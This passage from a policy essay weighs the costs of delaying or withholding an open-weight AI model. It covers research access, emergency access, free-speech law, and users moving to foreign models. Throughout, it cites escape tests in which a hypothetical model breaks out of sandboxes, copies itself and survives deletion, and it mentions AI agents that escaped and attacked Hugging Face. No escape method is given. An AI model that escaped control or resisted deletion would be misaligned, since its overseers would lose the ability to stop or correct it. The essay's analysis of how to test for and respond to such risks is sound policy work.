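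A large hospital can afford that, but a village clinic can't, and a clinic with a poor internet connection needs a model that runs on a cheap local machine. Models that fit on such machines are already far behind the flagships, as Mozilla's data showed. Heron needs eight data-centre chips, so withholding it wouldn't directly affect these clinics. They might lose out later if nobody could use Heron to train a smaller model.

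Speakers of small languages are in a similar position. Tse and colleagues list offline use and adaptation to neglected languages among the benefits of open weights, but give no measurements of these benefits. A language community that wants to fine-tune a model needs the weights. It will usually choose a model small enough to train on the computing it can afford, so an older model may be good enough if its original training data included enough of the language.

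Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, describes a report by two US House committees, which found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API. At that ratio, switching to a Chinese model would cut a monthly bill of $3,000 to $100. Few customers would save that much, since 30 is the upper end and a weaker model may need more tokens or more attempts to finish a job. The House report also doesn't estimate the cost of running a model privately.

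The same report cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens in its American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers shop around between models, so the share among all American users is probably lower. But OpenRouter's records don't include private use. The committees wanted to show that American companies depend on China, so they had a reason to emphasise high figures.

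Companies use open models for reasons besides price. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered it less flexibility, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Moonshot had withheld those weights, Anysphere would presumably have started from the next best open model, and its loss would have been the difference between the two.

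Industry groups make broader claims. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, argued that lower AI costs and other benefits of open-weight models reach users across industry sectors (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Its chief executive, Espinel (2026), had asked governments in August to preserve the choice between open and closed models. The claim about benefits may well be true, but the Alliance represents companies that build their products on other people's models and gain when those models are cheap. Chip makers also have an interest, because every extra model increases demand for hardware. So do Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell access to closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's source of revenue helps predict its position.

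A downloaded model also protects its users against sudden withdrawal. The American directive of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off even the selected security teams that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that security experts also worry that companies afraid of punishment might remove abilities defenders already rely on. People with a copy of an open model could have carried on working. But an older model provides most of this protection. A hospital that lost access to Fable that June, for example, would have benefited from having any competent model on its own servers.

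### A delay, a denial and the loss of open models altogether

Withholding one model would not end open models, though arguments about these costs often treat it that way. Nvidia's July 2026 industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that published weights carry "real and distinct risks" and objects to prohibiting them. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the letter also recommends that organisations save frontier-scale models for their hardest problems and use smaller ones for the rest. The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) likewise finds that many everyday business tasks don't need a frontier model. If so, most users could do without any particular frontier model for a while.

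The length of a restriction matters as much as its breadth. Suppose again that the next comparable open model arrives after four months on average. If a release is delayed by two weeks, its would-be users lose about 13 days of access to the model's abilities, because a comparable model might arrive during the delay. If the release is permanently denied, they lose four months on average. If a rule denied every model of that level, they would lose access to those abilities for as long as the rule lasted.

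The table gives rough judgements for a model like Heron.

| Who would use it | Two-week delay | Permanent denial of this model | No new open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who examine models' internals | A late start on projects that take months | No study of behaviour that only this model shows | Results from ageing models that may not apply to current ones |
| Incident responders | Serious only if an attack comes in those weeks and older models can't cope | Reliance on an older or rival model | A growing disadvantage against newer attackers |
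| Organisations with confidential data and servers | Two weeks with their present model | Poorer results until a rival publishes | A widening gap, or pressure to send records to a host |
| People with one graphics chip | Close to nothing | Loss of any smaller models made from it | Loss of all further progress on cheap hardware |

Even in the case shown in the last column, people keep every model that is already public, so the harm would start small and grow each year. A mistaken two-week delay is therefore a small loss for nearly everyone. The few people it could seriously harm are easy to identify, so it is possible to help them separately.

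### Access for researchers

A developer that delays publication could give vetted researchers early access to the weights. The researchers might receive a copy, or they might run experiments on the developer's machines, where they could read and edit activations but not download the weights.

Giving researchers their own copies of the weights is better for research but worse for security. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers it had approved, and about a week later somebody posted them on the forum 4chan. If each institution has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights during the delay, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five institutions and about 39% with fifty. One leak ends the delay for everybody, including the careless operators it was meant to hold back. A vetted laboratory could also run the model carelessly and lose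 control of it. OpenAI's agents got out even though its staff were experts.

Keeping the weights on the developer's machines reduces the risk of theft and lets the developer watch for an escape. But the developer can also monitor the research, refuse experiments it dislikes and end researchers' access before an embarrassing result comes out. An independent institute could run the machines instead.

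Under either arrangement, someone has to choose which researchers get access. Students, independent researchers and people at little-known universities are likely to be left out, as are those in countries that the developer or its government distrusts. They would be unable to replicate the approved researchers' findings. This is tolerable for a delay of a few weeks, since they can check the results once the weights are public, but if release is permanently denied they might never be able to.

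### Access in an emergency

Anthropic and OpenAI both let vetted security workers use hosted models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has a tier called Defense Access, which covers incident response and malware analysis, the work Anthropic's models had refused to do for Hugging Face. Individuals, including open-source maintainers, can apply for this tier. Anthropic requires applicants to verify their identity, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security controls. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, has an invitation-only level for the most permissive models. OpenAI has also committed $10 million in API credits to defensive work.

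Such access has to exist before the emergency. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme only after the intrusion. A company that discovers an attack on a Saturday can't wait until Monday for someone to review its application, so a useful scheme would need either advance enrolment or reviewers on duty around the clock.

Many defenders will never enrol in early-access programmes. IAPS, a think tank that favours giving defenders early access, acknowledges in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that many of them lack the money, expertise or trust to use AI for defence, especially in critical infrastructure. OpenAI has started a pilot that offers public bodies and water systems training and practical help along with access. This is a sensible response, but it begins with a small group. Aspen Digital wants public rules for early access, with eligibility based on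 how much damage disrupting an organisation would cause. That is a reasonable way to ration scarce places, but it gives small charities and regional newspapers low priority.

Hosted emergency access doesn't help people who can't send their data to an outsider. In July, Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it. If it had used OpenAI's hosted models, it would have sent the evidence, including its own credentials, to the company whose agents had broken in.

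Hosted emergency access lets response teams use a suspect model without receiving its weights. If a criminal steals a vetted user's account, or the user misuses it, the provider can close it. This makes hosted access much safer for preventing a loss of control than sending copies of the model to hundreds of teams. Teams that need to run a model locally could keep an older open model installed and use the hosted one when confidentiality allows.

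### Releasing a smaller model

A developer could withhold its largest model and publish a smaller one, which would satisfy many users. By early September people had downloaded GLM-5.3-Flash nearly five times as often as the full GLM-5.3. One person can download a model many times, but the difference is consistent with the smaller model's lower hardware requirements. A smaller model would suit clinics, language communities and most businesses. It would be less useful to hospitals that want the best possible results on difficult cases, and of little use to researchers studying something that only the large model does.

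The smaller version may not be safer in every respect. Developers often train small models on the answers of large ones, and some of the large model's harmful behavior could carry over with its skills. A small model is also much cheaper for a rogue agent to run, so hardware would be less of a barrier. Heron's developer would therefore have to put the smaller version through the same escape and survival tests. If it failed them, publishing it could be worse than publishing Heron, because a far larger number of careless operators could run it.

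### What somebody would have to record

Commey's model takes the benefits of release as an input, and suggests that anyone reviewing a release should measure how much safeguards hinder legitimate work separately from how much misuse they deter. Estimating *C* for a real delay would require records of at least the following:

- Research: which projects stopped or waited, for how long, which older model the researchers used instead, and whether their results held when they repeated the work on the new one.
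- Requests for access: how many people applied, how long each decision took, and who was refused, by country, type of institution and reason.
- Security incidents: how often hosted models blocked genuine defensive work, how many hours this cost, and what the team used instead.
- Price: the full cost of a completed task on the withheld model's hosted version, on the best available open model and on private hardware, including staff.
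- Language and offline use: how well the available models perform in particular languages and on cheap machines, measured before and after a release.
- Withdrawals: how many days users went without a hosted model, and what they could not do in that time.
- Leaks: any copies that escaped from vetted users, and any incidents that the vetted users themselves caused.

Most of this would take years and the cooperation of competing companies, but Hugging Face could start one useful experiment now. It still has a reconstruction of the 17,600 actions, with answers its staff have checked. It could give the same logs to open models of different ages and sizes and count how many commands each one deciphers correctly. If a model from 2025 did nearly as well as GLM-5.2, a delay of several months would do little to hinder incident responders on this kind of task. Even a six-week delay would have seriously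 hindered Hugging Face if only GLM-5.2 could decipher the commands.

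## Free expression, fair procedure and concentrated control

A government that can forbid a company to publish a file has a power that American courts have long distrusted. A restriction also leaves control of the most capable models with the few companies that host them. Both harms are hard to measure in dollars, so estimates of *C* often omit them.

The free-speech objection applies only to government restrictions. The First Amendment to the US Constitution doesn't stop a company from withholding its own work. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 would therefore have raised no constitutional problem even if the company were based in California, though a US government order to withhold the model might have.

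### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is an order or licensing rule that stops a publication before it happens, instead of punishing the publisher afterwards if it broke the law. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not overcome the "heavy presumption" against prior restraints. Justice Potter Stewart, who voted with the majority, could not say that publication would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

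Courts are this strict for several reasons. A ban keeps the public from ever judging the material for itself. A single official can impose it without the trial that a punishment would require. Officials whose job is to look for dangerous publications tend to conclude that publications are dangerous. A delay can also destroy the value of something topical, even if the publisher eventually wins.

All of this applies to a review of model weights, but punishment after publication is much less effective for weights than for most publications. A newspaper can pay damages for libel, whereas a developer can't undo the release of a model and may not have the money to pay for the harm it causes.

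The nearest precedent is from 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily banned the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would infringe the right to publish, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. His argument is much like the case for delaying a model's release, but no appeals court ever ruled on it. The government dropped the case six months later because a newspaper had printed similar information, which made the ban pointless.

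*The Once and Future Fable 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further than the judge did. It argues that people who want to keep sovereignty over sufficiently advanced AI will need various controls on it, and that nobody designed the First Amendment for this situation. That may be true, but officials who believed it could set aside the courts whenever they thought a model was advanced enough.

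### The encryption cases

In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it online. According to SAN, an American news outlet, he would have had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first, so he sued.

A federal trial judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the text in which programmers write software, is speech, and later that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for decisions, and that applicants had no proper access to a court. But that September the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and decided to rehear the case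 before more judges. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing could take place, and a trial judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003.

*Bernstein* therefore left no binding appellate precedent, though people often cite it as if it had. CounterPunch's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* (2026), for example, relies on the Ninth Circuit's decision without mentioning that the court withdrew it.

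*Junger v. Daley* did produce a lasting decision. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In 1998 a trial judge ruled against him on the grounds that such code was mainly a functional device. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, reversed that ruling in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and compared it to a musical score, which musicians can read even though most people can't.

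The Sixth Circuit sent the case back because the government had changed the export rules; it did not strike them down. It added that judges should consider what encryption software can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. Even in those four states, a court could therefore accept that code is speech and still uphold a restriction on it.

### Are weights expression?

CounterPunch's argument for protecting weights is short:

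1. Code is speech.
2. AI models are code.
3. Therefore AI models are speech, and the government may not control them.

The first premise is too broad. Courts have protected code where it communicates something to people, but have still allowed limits on what it does. In 2001 another federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted the program's function.

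The second premise is doubtful too. A model's weights are a list of perhaps a trillion numbers that nobody wrote, and nobody could read them the way a programmer reads the source code that trains the model. SAN reports that Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, sees no reason to assume that the First Amendment protects the distribution of weights, unlike research papers and human-readable code.

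The conclusion also goes further than the premises. The government can control speech in some circumstances, as the libel laws show.

The opposing argument needs more steps:

1. The First Amendment protects code because, and as far as, it communicates ideas to people.
2. Weights tell a machine what to compute and communicate almost nothing to a reader.
3. A developer who can't publish the weights can still publish everything it knows about the model.
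4. Therefore the government may regulate weights as it regulates other machines.

The second step is the weakest, because interpretability researchers do study weights and learn things that the developer never wrote down. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, found a model's internal representation of being tested. One reply is that biologists also learn from viruses, and nobody thinks that mailing someone a virus is speech. But weights are more like a published dataset than a virus is, and judges might well protect a dataset as speech.

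Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, bases another argument on two lines of Supreme Court cases. One gives Americans a right to receive information whatever its source. The other protects editorial control, which Barthold thinks includes a company's choices about training data, alignment objectives and guardrails. His paper is about a model's answers, so it applies to weights only if restricting the weights also restricts the answers. A ban on printing presses would restrict books in this way, but someone who can't download a model may still be able to put the same questions to a hosted copy. The argument is strongest when the developer offers no hosted service, or when the host refuses questions that a downloaded copy would answer.

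The reason for a restriction may matter as much as the nature of weights. Officials who withhold a model because it explains how to grow a virus are objecting to what it tells people, whereas withholding Heron because it breaks out of sandboxes and copies itself is an objection to what it does, which can put people at risk even if nobody reads its output. American courts are usually much more tolerant of restrictions based on what something does than of those based on what it says. A restriction based on loss of control could therefore be easier to defend than many based on misuse, provided that loss of control is the real reason for it.

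### A licensing scheme that could survive either answer

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. This seems right, because if Congress left the protections out and a court later decided that weights are speech, the whole scheme could collapse, perhaps during an emergency. If the court decided otherwise, the protections would have added some delay and paperwork, but would still have exposed some bad decisions.

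The obvious model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland*. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland prosecuted him, although it admitted that the board would have approved the film. In 1965 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction and set conditions for any such board. The censor must go to court and prove that the material is unprotected. Any ban before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the status quo, and the court must rule promptly.

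The Supreme Court has since relaxed these rules for some permits that don't depend on what anybody says, such as permits for events in a park. These permits need clear standards and effective court review, but not the full *Freedman* procedure. A licence that depended only on escape tests might qualify for the lighter treatment. We should still ask whether the full procedure could work for a model like Heron.

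**The burden of proof.** Under the hypothetical test described earlier, a flagged model has about an 8% chance of being dangerous. An agency that had to prove a flagged model more likely dangerous than not would lose, even when the break-even rule favoured a delay. Two independent alarms would raise the chance to 45%, which is still too low, and a third would raise it to 88%, which is enough. Stewart's requirement that harm "surely" result would be harder still to meet. If courts protected weights as strongly as they protected the Pentagon Papers, hardly any restriction based on loss of control would survive.

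Congress could avoid this by not requiring the agency to prove that Heron would escape. The agency would instead have to prove that Heron failed a published test, that no comparable open model is available, and that a delay of a stated length would accomplish something specific. That burden would be demanding but possible to meet. The developer would have to hand over the model and its own test results, since nobody else has them, but the agency would still have to persuade the judge.

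**Speed.** A film censor can watch a film in an afternoon, while a good escape test may take weeks. A law could give the agency 14 days to decide and a court another 30, after which the developer could publish unless the agency had won. If the next comparable open model arrives after four months on average, as assumed earlier, there is about a 30% chance that one will appear within those 44 days:

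1 − e^(−3 × 44/365) ≈ 0.30

The agency would then usually have to drop the case, as the government did with *The Progressive*, and a year of litigation would help nobody.

If a trial judge allows publication and the developer releases the weights, a later appeals ruling against publication can't recall them. The law would need a short automatic hold while the agency appeals, with a firm limit so that the agency couldn't use appeals to extend every delay.

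**Secret evidence.** Judges can read classified material in private, but a company can't answer evidence it isn't allowed to see. Britain gives some people in this position a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret material. This is a poor substitute for knowing the case against you, because the advocate generally can't discuss the material with the client after seeing it.

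Secret evidence should be less of a problem in loss-of-control cases than in espionage cases. If the evidence is that Heron survived deletion in 12 of 40 runs, the developer has Heron and can repeat the runs. The government would seldom need a secret source to make its case. An agency that claimed a loss-of-control danger but relied entirely on classified intelligence would deserve extra suspicion.

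A judge can't tell from a transcript whether the simulated cloud environment used in a test was realistic. Courts can appoint their own experts, but many people who understand these tests work or have worked for the developer's competitors. Published pass marks would help, because the judge would only have to decide whether the testers followed the procedure. They would help less if the developer claimed that the test itself was flawed.

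The file might include evidence that is dangerous to publish, such as instructions that reliably make Heron escape. A court could seal those instructions and publish the rest, including the number of runs, the number of escapes and the pass mark. Outsiders could then check whether the agency had followed its own rules, but not whether the result was correct. Vetted researchers could repeat the test, but each extra person who sees the instructions makes a leak a little more likely.

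*Freedman*'s conditions could therefore work for a short delay based on tests that the developer can repeat, but they work badly for an urgent order based on secret intelligence, which is closer to what the American government issued in June 2026.

### Identity checks, monitoring and nationality

A restriction on one company also affects people who have never dealt with it. If only vetted people may download a model, anyone who wants it must prove who they are and perhaps explain what they want it for. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad. The Court thought having to ask would deter people from reading such material. A rule that made Americans register before downloading a Chinese model might face a similar objection, though a model does much more than a pamphlet.

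People who can't download a model have to use it through a host, which can record what they ask. That matters to a journalist with a confidential source or a patient with an embarrassing illness. The same monitoring could catch an escaping AI agent, but cloud companies may be able to detect one without reading anybody's private questions.

Nationality is even less relevant to a loss of control, because a careless American operator is as dangerous as a careless Canadian one. A rule against foreigners makes sense only as a defence against foreign governments and their agents, and even then it excludes many people who don't act for a foreign government.

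Commentators often discuss proposals as if they were already law, so it helps to separate them:

| Measure | Effect on outsiders | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Barred foreign nationals, and in practice cut off everyone | In force 12–30 June, then lifted |
| Interim final rule on remote access to computing | Controls some foreign data-centre activities | Issued 16 November |
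| White House role in the GPT-5.6 preview | Officials approved customers one by one | An informal request that OpenAI accepted |
| Cyber access programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI | Applicants must pass the company's checks | Company policy |
| Congressional proposals to license open models | Could make uploading or downloading a crime | Apparently never enacted |
| Tests before release for all highly capable models | Could delay access to some models | Proposal by Anthropic's chief executive |

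*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, describes the November rule. The rule concerns computing power and chips, not the publication of weights, but rules on remote access give data centres a reason to find out who their customers are.

The criminal penalties come from a series of bipartisan proposals that AI Frontiers described in August 2025. The proposals would have allowed open release only for low-risk frontier models. Liability for downloading seems especially hard to justify on loss-of-control grounds, because it would threaten a student who runs a model on a locked-down laptop and would come after the weights had spread.

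### Discretion and the June 2026 directive

The June directive shows what can happen without any of these safeguards. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic had as little as ninety minutes to comply and that the government never publicly disclosed a specific threat. An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Ten days before the directive, President Trump had ordered agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release.

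The government lifted the directive in the same way, through private negotiation. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Those promises may be sensible, but other companies can't learn from them how to avoid the same treatment, and the public can't tell whether they addressed the original worry.

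Only one lawsuit over the directive appears to have reached a court. Legion, a California legal software company, sued in late June because its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reported that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The company argued about the scope of export law and, according to SAN, made no First Amendment claim. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the case in early July, after the government had lifted the directive. No judge has therefore decided whether the directive was lawful.

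The directive lasted less than three weeks and ended before a court could rule on it, as short restrictions often do, so the government remains free to do the same again. A law with *Freedman*'s conditions would have required the government to start the court case itself.

A separate dispute gives some idea of how judges treat national security claims. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism, and that the company had not received the notice it was due. She wrote that invoking national security "is not a blank check" for punishing critics, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports. But on 25 September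 a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in Anthropic's other lawsuit, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

Neither case concerned the publication of weights or ruled on the June directive. Together they suggest that neither developers nor officials can be sure whether the courts will accept a weak security claim. Lin's findings are also a reason to worry about any vague power to withhold models, since the same officials could use it against a company they had quarrelled with.

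Informal pressure is even harder to challenge. The Guardian reported, according to SAN, that the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group at first, with the government approving each customer. OpenAI agreed, so there was no order to challenge in court. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had only "advised" distributors which books were objectionable, because the distributors understood the advice as a threat. A court would need evidence of a similar threat before it treated the request to OpenAI the same way.

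The blogger thezvi reports in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that the White House also stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. He thinks a formal approval system for the very largest models could be good, but he agrees with the policy analyst Neil Chilson that arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour insiders. The administration has since adopted a framework for AI models but had not published it by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covered. If a rule is secret, developers can't comply with its threshold because they aren't allowed to read it, and nobody can measure how often it restricts models by mistake.

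### Legality, necessity and proportionality

Most other countries don't share the United States' strong presumption against prior restraint. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights both allow restrictions on expression that pass certain tests. Broadly, a restriction must be based on law that people can read and understand in advance (legality), pursue an accepted aim such as national security or public safety, meet a real need (necessity), and do no more damage than the aim justifies (proportionality).

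European law is also unsettled on whether weights count as expression. But European courts apply similar tests to interference with privacy, so identity checks and prompt monitoring would have to pass them even if weights were not expression.

The European Court of Human Rights applied the tests to a prior restraint in the *Spycatcher* case of 1991. British courts had stopped newspapers from printing the memoirs of a former intelligence officer, Peter Wright. The Court accepted the ban for the first year, while the contents were largely secret. It found that the ban violated freedom of expression once a publisher had released the book in the United States, because anyone in Britain could then get a copy. This reasoning is very close to a marginal-risk test. It implies that a government could lawfully hold back Heron in March but have to allow its release in June, after a rival had published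 an equally dangerous model.

The tests also distinguish between existing measures quite well. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the classified threshold in Trump's executive order with the EU's power to evaluate models, which rests on a published law. The EU's approach is much more likely to satisfy the legality test. The article also raises the question of what recourse people have if a restriction excludes them, and the directive offered foreign users none.

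For Heron, the strong evidence would probably justify withholding the weights until the developer fixes the problem, if a published law allowed it. The ambiguous evidence would justify a three-week delay to run a better experiment, but a permanent ban would fail the proportionality test because a much smaller restriction would serve the same purpose. A ban on foreign users would fail the necessity test in either case, since all careless domestic operators would still have access. These tests can't settle everything, because judges tend to defer to governments on national security and two reasonable courts could weigh a 1% chance of a disaster very differently.

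### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

Fair procedure limits how officials use their power, but it doesn't address how much control a restriction leaves with a few companies. That concentration was a central complaint in the industry letter that Nvidia and others published on 24 July 2026. The signatories argue that closed models can be breached, be misused or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They say that concentrating advanced AI in a few such models makes this worse because it creates "a small number of single points of failure", weakens competition and leaves critical technology with a few providers. They want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms" and oppose "premature restrictions" on open models.

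Recent events support part of this argument. One letter from Lutnick was enough to switch off two models for every user in the world, and the July intrusion into Hugging Face began inside a closed developer that was slow to notice it. When more people depend on a few hosts, a government or an intruder can affect them all by targeting fewer places. However, the letter in favor of openness treats it mostly as a source of safety, and gives no evidence that outsiders could stop a published model that was already running out of control.

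Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, declined to sign. In a reply on the company's website, he writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agrees that they widen access, give customers more control and help competition in at least some uses. He argues that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about his security concerns, since the actors he fears are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

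He would still keep advanced chips out of China, act against large-scale distillation and require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His main concern is authoritarian governments with powerful AI. His second is cyber and biological attacks, along with models that have "serious alignment problems", which is the closest he comes to mentioning loss of control. He thinks open models may be riskier because nobody can withdraw them or easily monitor their use, but he would judge them by their test results.

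Amodei also rejects the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence takes years. He presents this misuse argument as a possibility, and neither he nor the letter provides measurements on this point.

The two sides are closer than their public dispute suggested. The letter supports rigorous evaluation, and Amodei opposes a general ban. They disagree about whether developers should have to pass tests before publishing or the government should wait for demonstrated harm before intervening. The gap is small if harm demonstrated in a realistic test counts, but if someone must be hurt first, the letter's standard is unsuitable for a release that nobody can reverse.

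Each side would profit from the policies it recommends. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train or run models, and it would lose Chinese customers under Amodei's chip controls. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. Many of the letter's backers also want to curb the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder. Google and OpenAI did not sign the letter at first but later did, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

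Anthropic sells hosted access, so cheap open models take its customers. Amodei admits that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal. According to The Decoder, the New York Times report on OpenAI's private lobbying against Chinese open models also named Anthropic. A company can oppose a ban on the whole category and still lobby for narrower limits, so the report doesn't strictly contradict Amodei, but it is a reason to judge Anthropic by the laws it supports. His proposal on distillation would also make it harder for rivals to learn from Anthropic's models.

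Mandatory tests could strengthen the large companies too. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that restricting access may favour them. Testing an open model properly means fine-tuning many variants, which a small developer may be unable to afford. Amodei speaks favourably of proposals that would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities. This exemption would protect most small developers, but not one that builds a frontier model cheaply. Large companies have most reason to fear that kind of competitor. A government could deal with this by paying for the tests.

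David Sacks, a prominent critic of Anthropic, objects to any new agency. He calls the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes his warning that models would wait in long queues for approval while China adopted no such rules. Fixed deadlines would deal with the queues if the agency had enough staff to meet them.

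In his reply, Amodei does not say what would happen to a model that failed the test. If its developer could publish it anyway, the test would be a disclosure rule and would raise few free-speech objections. If failing blocked publication, the test would be a licensing requirement, and Congress would have to decide who sets the pass mark, how long a refusal lasts and which court hears the appeal.

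## Displacement to foreign and less visible channels

A restriction can be lawful, fair and based on good tests, and still fail because people find a way around it. Users can switch to a foreign model. Developers can publish from another country, or keep their strongest models for their own staff. Unpublished weights can also leak or be stolen.

Each of these four responses lowers *r*, the share of the expected loss that a delay averts. If the workaround is more dangerous than the release would have been, *r* is negative, and no loss is large enough to justify the delay. The responses also differ in what outsiders can still observe, which matters because people have to notice a rogue agent before they can stop it.

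### Users who switch to a foreign model

A company that loses access to one hosted model can often switch to another within a day, and one that wanted to download an American model can download a Chinese one instead. American regulators can't make a Chinese developer hand over its test results or report incidents. Researchers lose less than regulators do, since they can download the foreign model and test it themselves.

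The best evidence on switching comes from June 2026, when a US national-security order led Anthropic to turn off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 19 days. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports growing interest in open models afterwards, especially Chinese ones. Haitham Mengad, a music start-up co-founder who had relied on Fable, called the episode "a powerful moment" for seeing open source as an alternative. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes the policy expert Saif Khan, who expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". This anecdote and cautious forecast do not show how many customers switched.

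Dawn also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on the routing service OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. The order doesn't explain this decline well, because it came on 12 June. If the share fell steadily over the five months, almost all of the decline happened before the order. If the share instead stayed at 55% until the order, and 33% is the average for the whole of June, it would have had to drop to about 20% for the rest of the month.

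That is hard to believe, because both of Anthropic's models were only a few days old. Customers who lost them could go back to whatever they had used the week before, including Anthropic's older models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the government also asked to limit, was new too. The restrictions could still have frightened customers away from American companies in general, but that would probably take longer than two and a half weeks.

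Price better explains most of the fall. Dawn says open models were already gaining users because closed ones kept getting more expensive. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* likewise says Chinese models win "largely on price", since any company with servers can offer them and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Better models also came out. DeepSeek published V4 in April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.2 at about the time of the order, so even a sudden jump in mid-June could have come from either the order or the new model.

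A falling share needn't mean falling use, either. If OpenRouter's total traffic grew by more than two-thirds over those months (55/33 ≈ 1.67), the three companies handled more traffic in June than in January. Daily figures for each model would help separate these effects. The most useful comparison would be between customers who had started using Fable and similar customers who hadn't.

The June order is also an imperfect guide to the effects of withholding weights, because it took away hosted models. If Heron's developer withheld the weights but sold hosted access, most customers would have no reason to leave. Those who need their own copy would be the most likely to switch.

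### Developers who publish from another country

A developer facing a strict rule could have a foreign subsidiary post the weights, or move its staff and computing abroad before it trains the model. Its old government would lose any right to see test results before release. Researchers could still examine the published weights, but if the new country required no safety report, they might never learn what the developer had found.

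No developer appears to have moved abroad to avoid a limit on publishing weights, which is unsurprising since no government seems to have blocked such a release. The nearest case is Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. After it moved to Singapore, Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. According to ChinaTalk, a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed. The think tank FDD (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities were still investigating whether Manus had broken export-control law in trying to leave. ChinaTalk expects the October draft controls to require licences for such deals, so a company could not avoid China's controls by moving its head office abroad.

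The Manus dispute was about trade and national control of technology, not the safety of a release, but it shows that a government can hold on to a company whose founders and assets are still within its reach. A government has less power over engineers who take jobs abroad and start again, though they would need someone else to provide the chips and money.

Developers can avoid a restriction more easily by changing the model or its release date than by relocating. ChinaTalk points out that a Chinese laboratory could design a model just under the draft's limit of two trillion parameters, or rush out a large model early to benefit from the exemption for technology that is already public. A rushed release probably gets less testing, so announcing a restriction months in advance can encourage the careless releases that the restriction is meant to prevent.

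### Weights that leak

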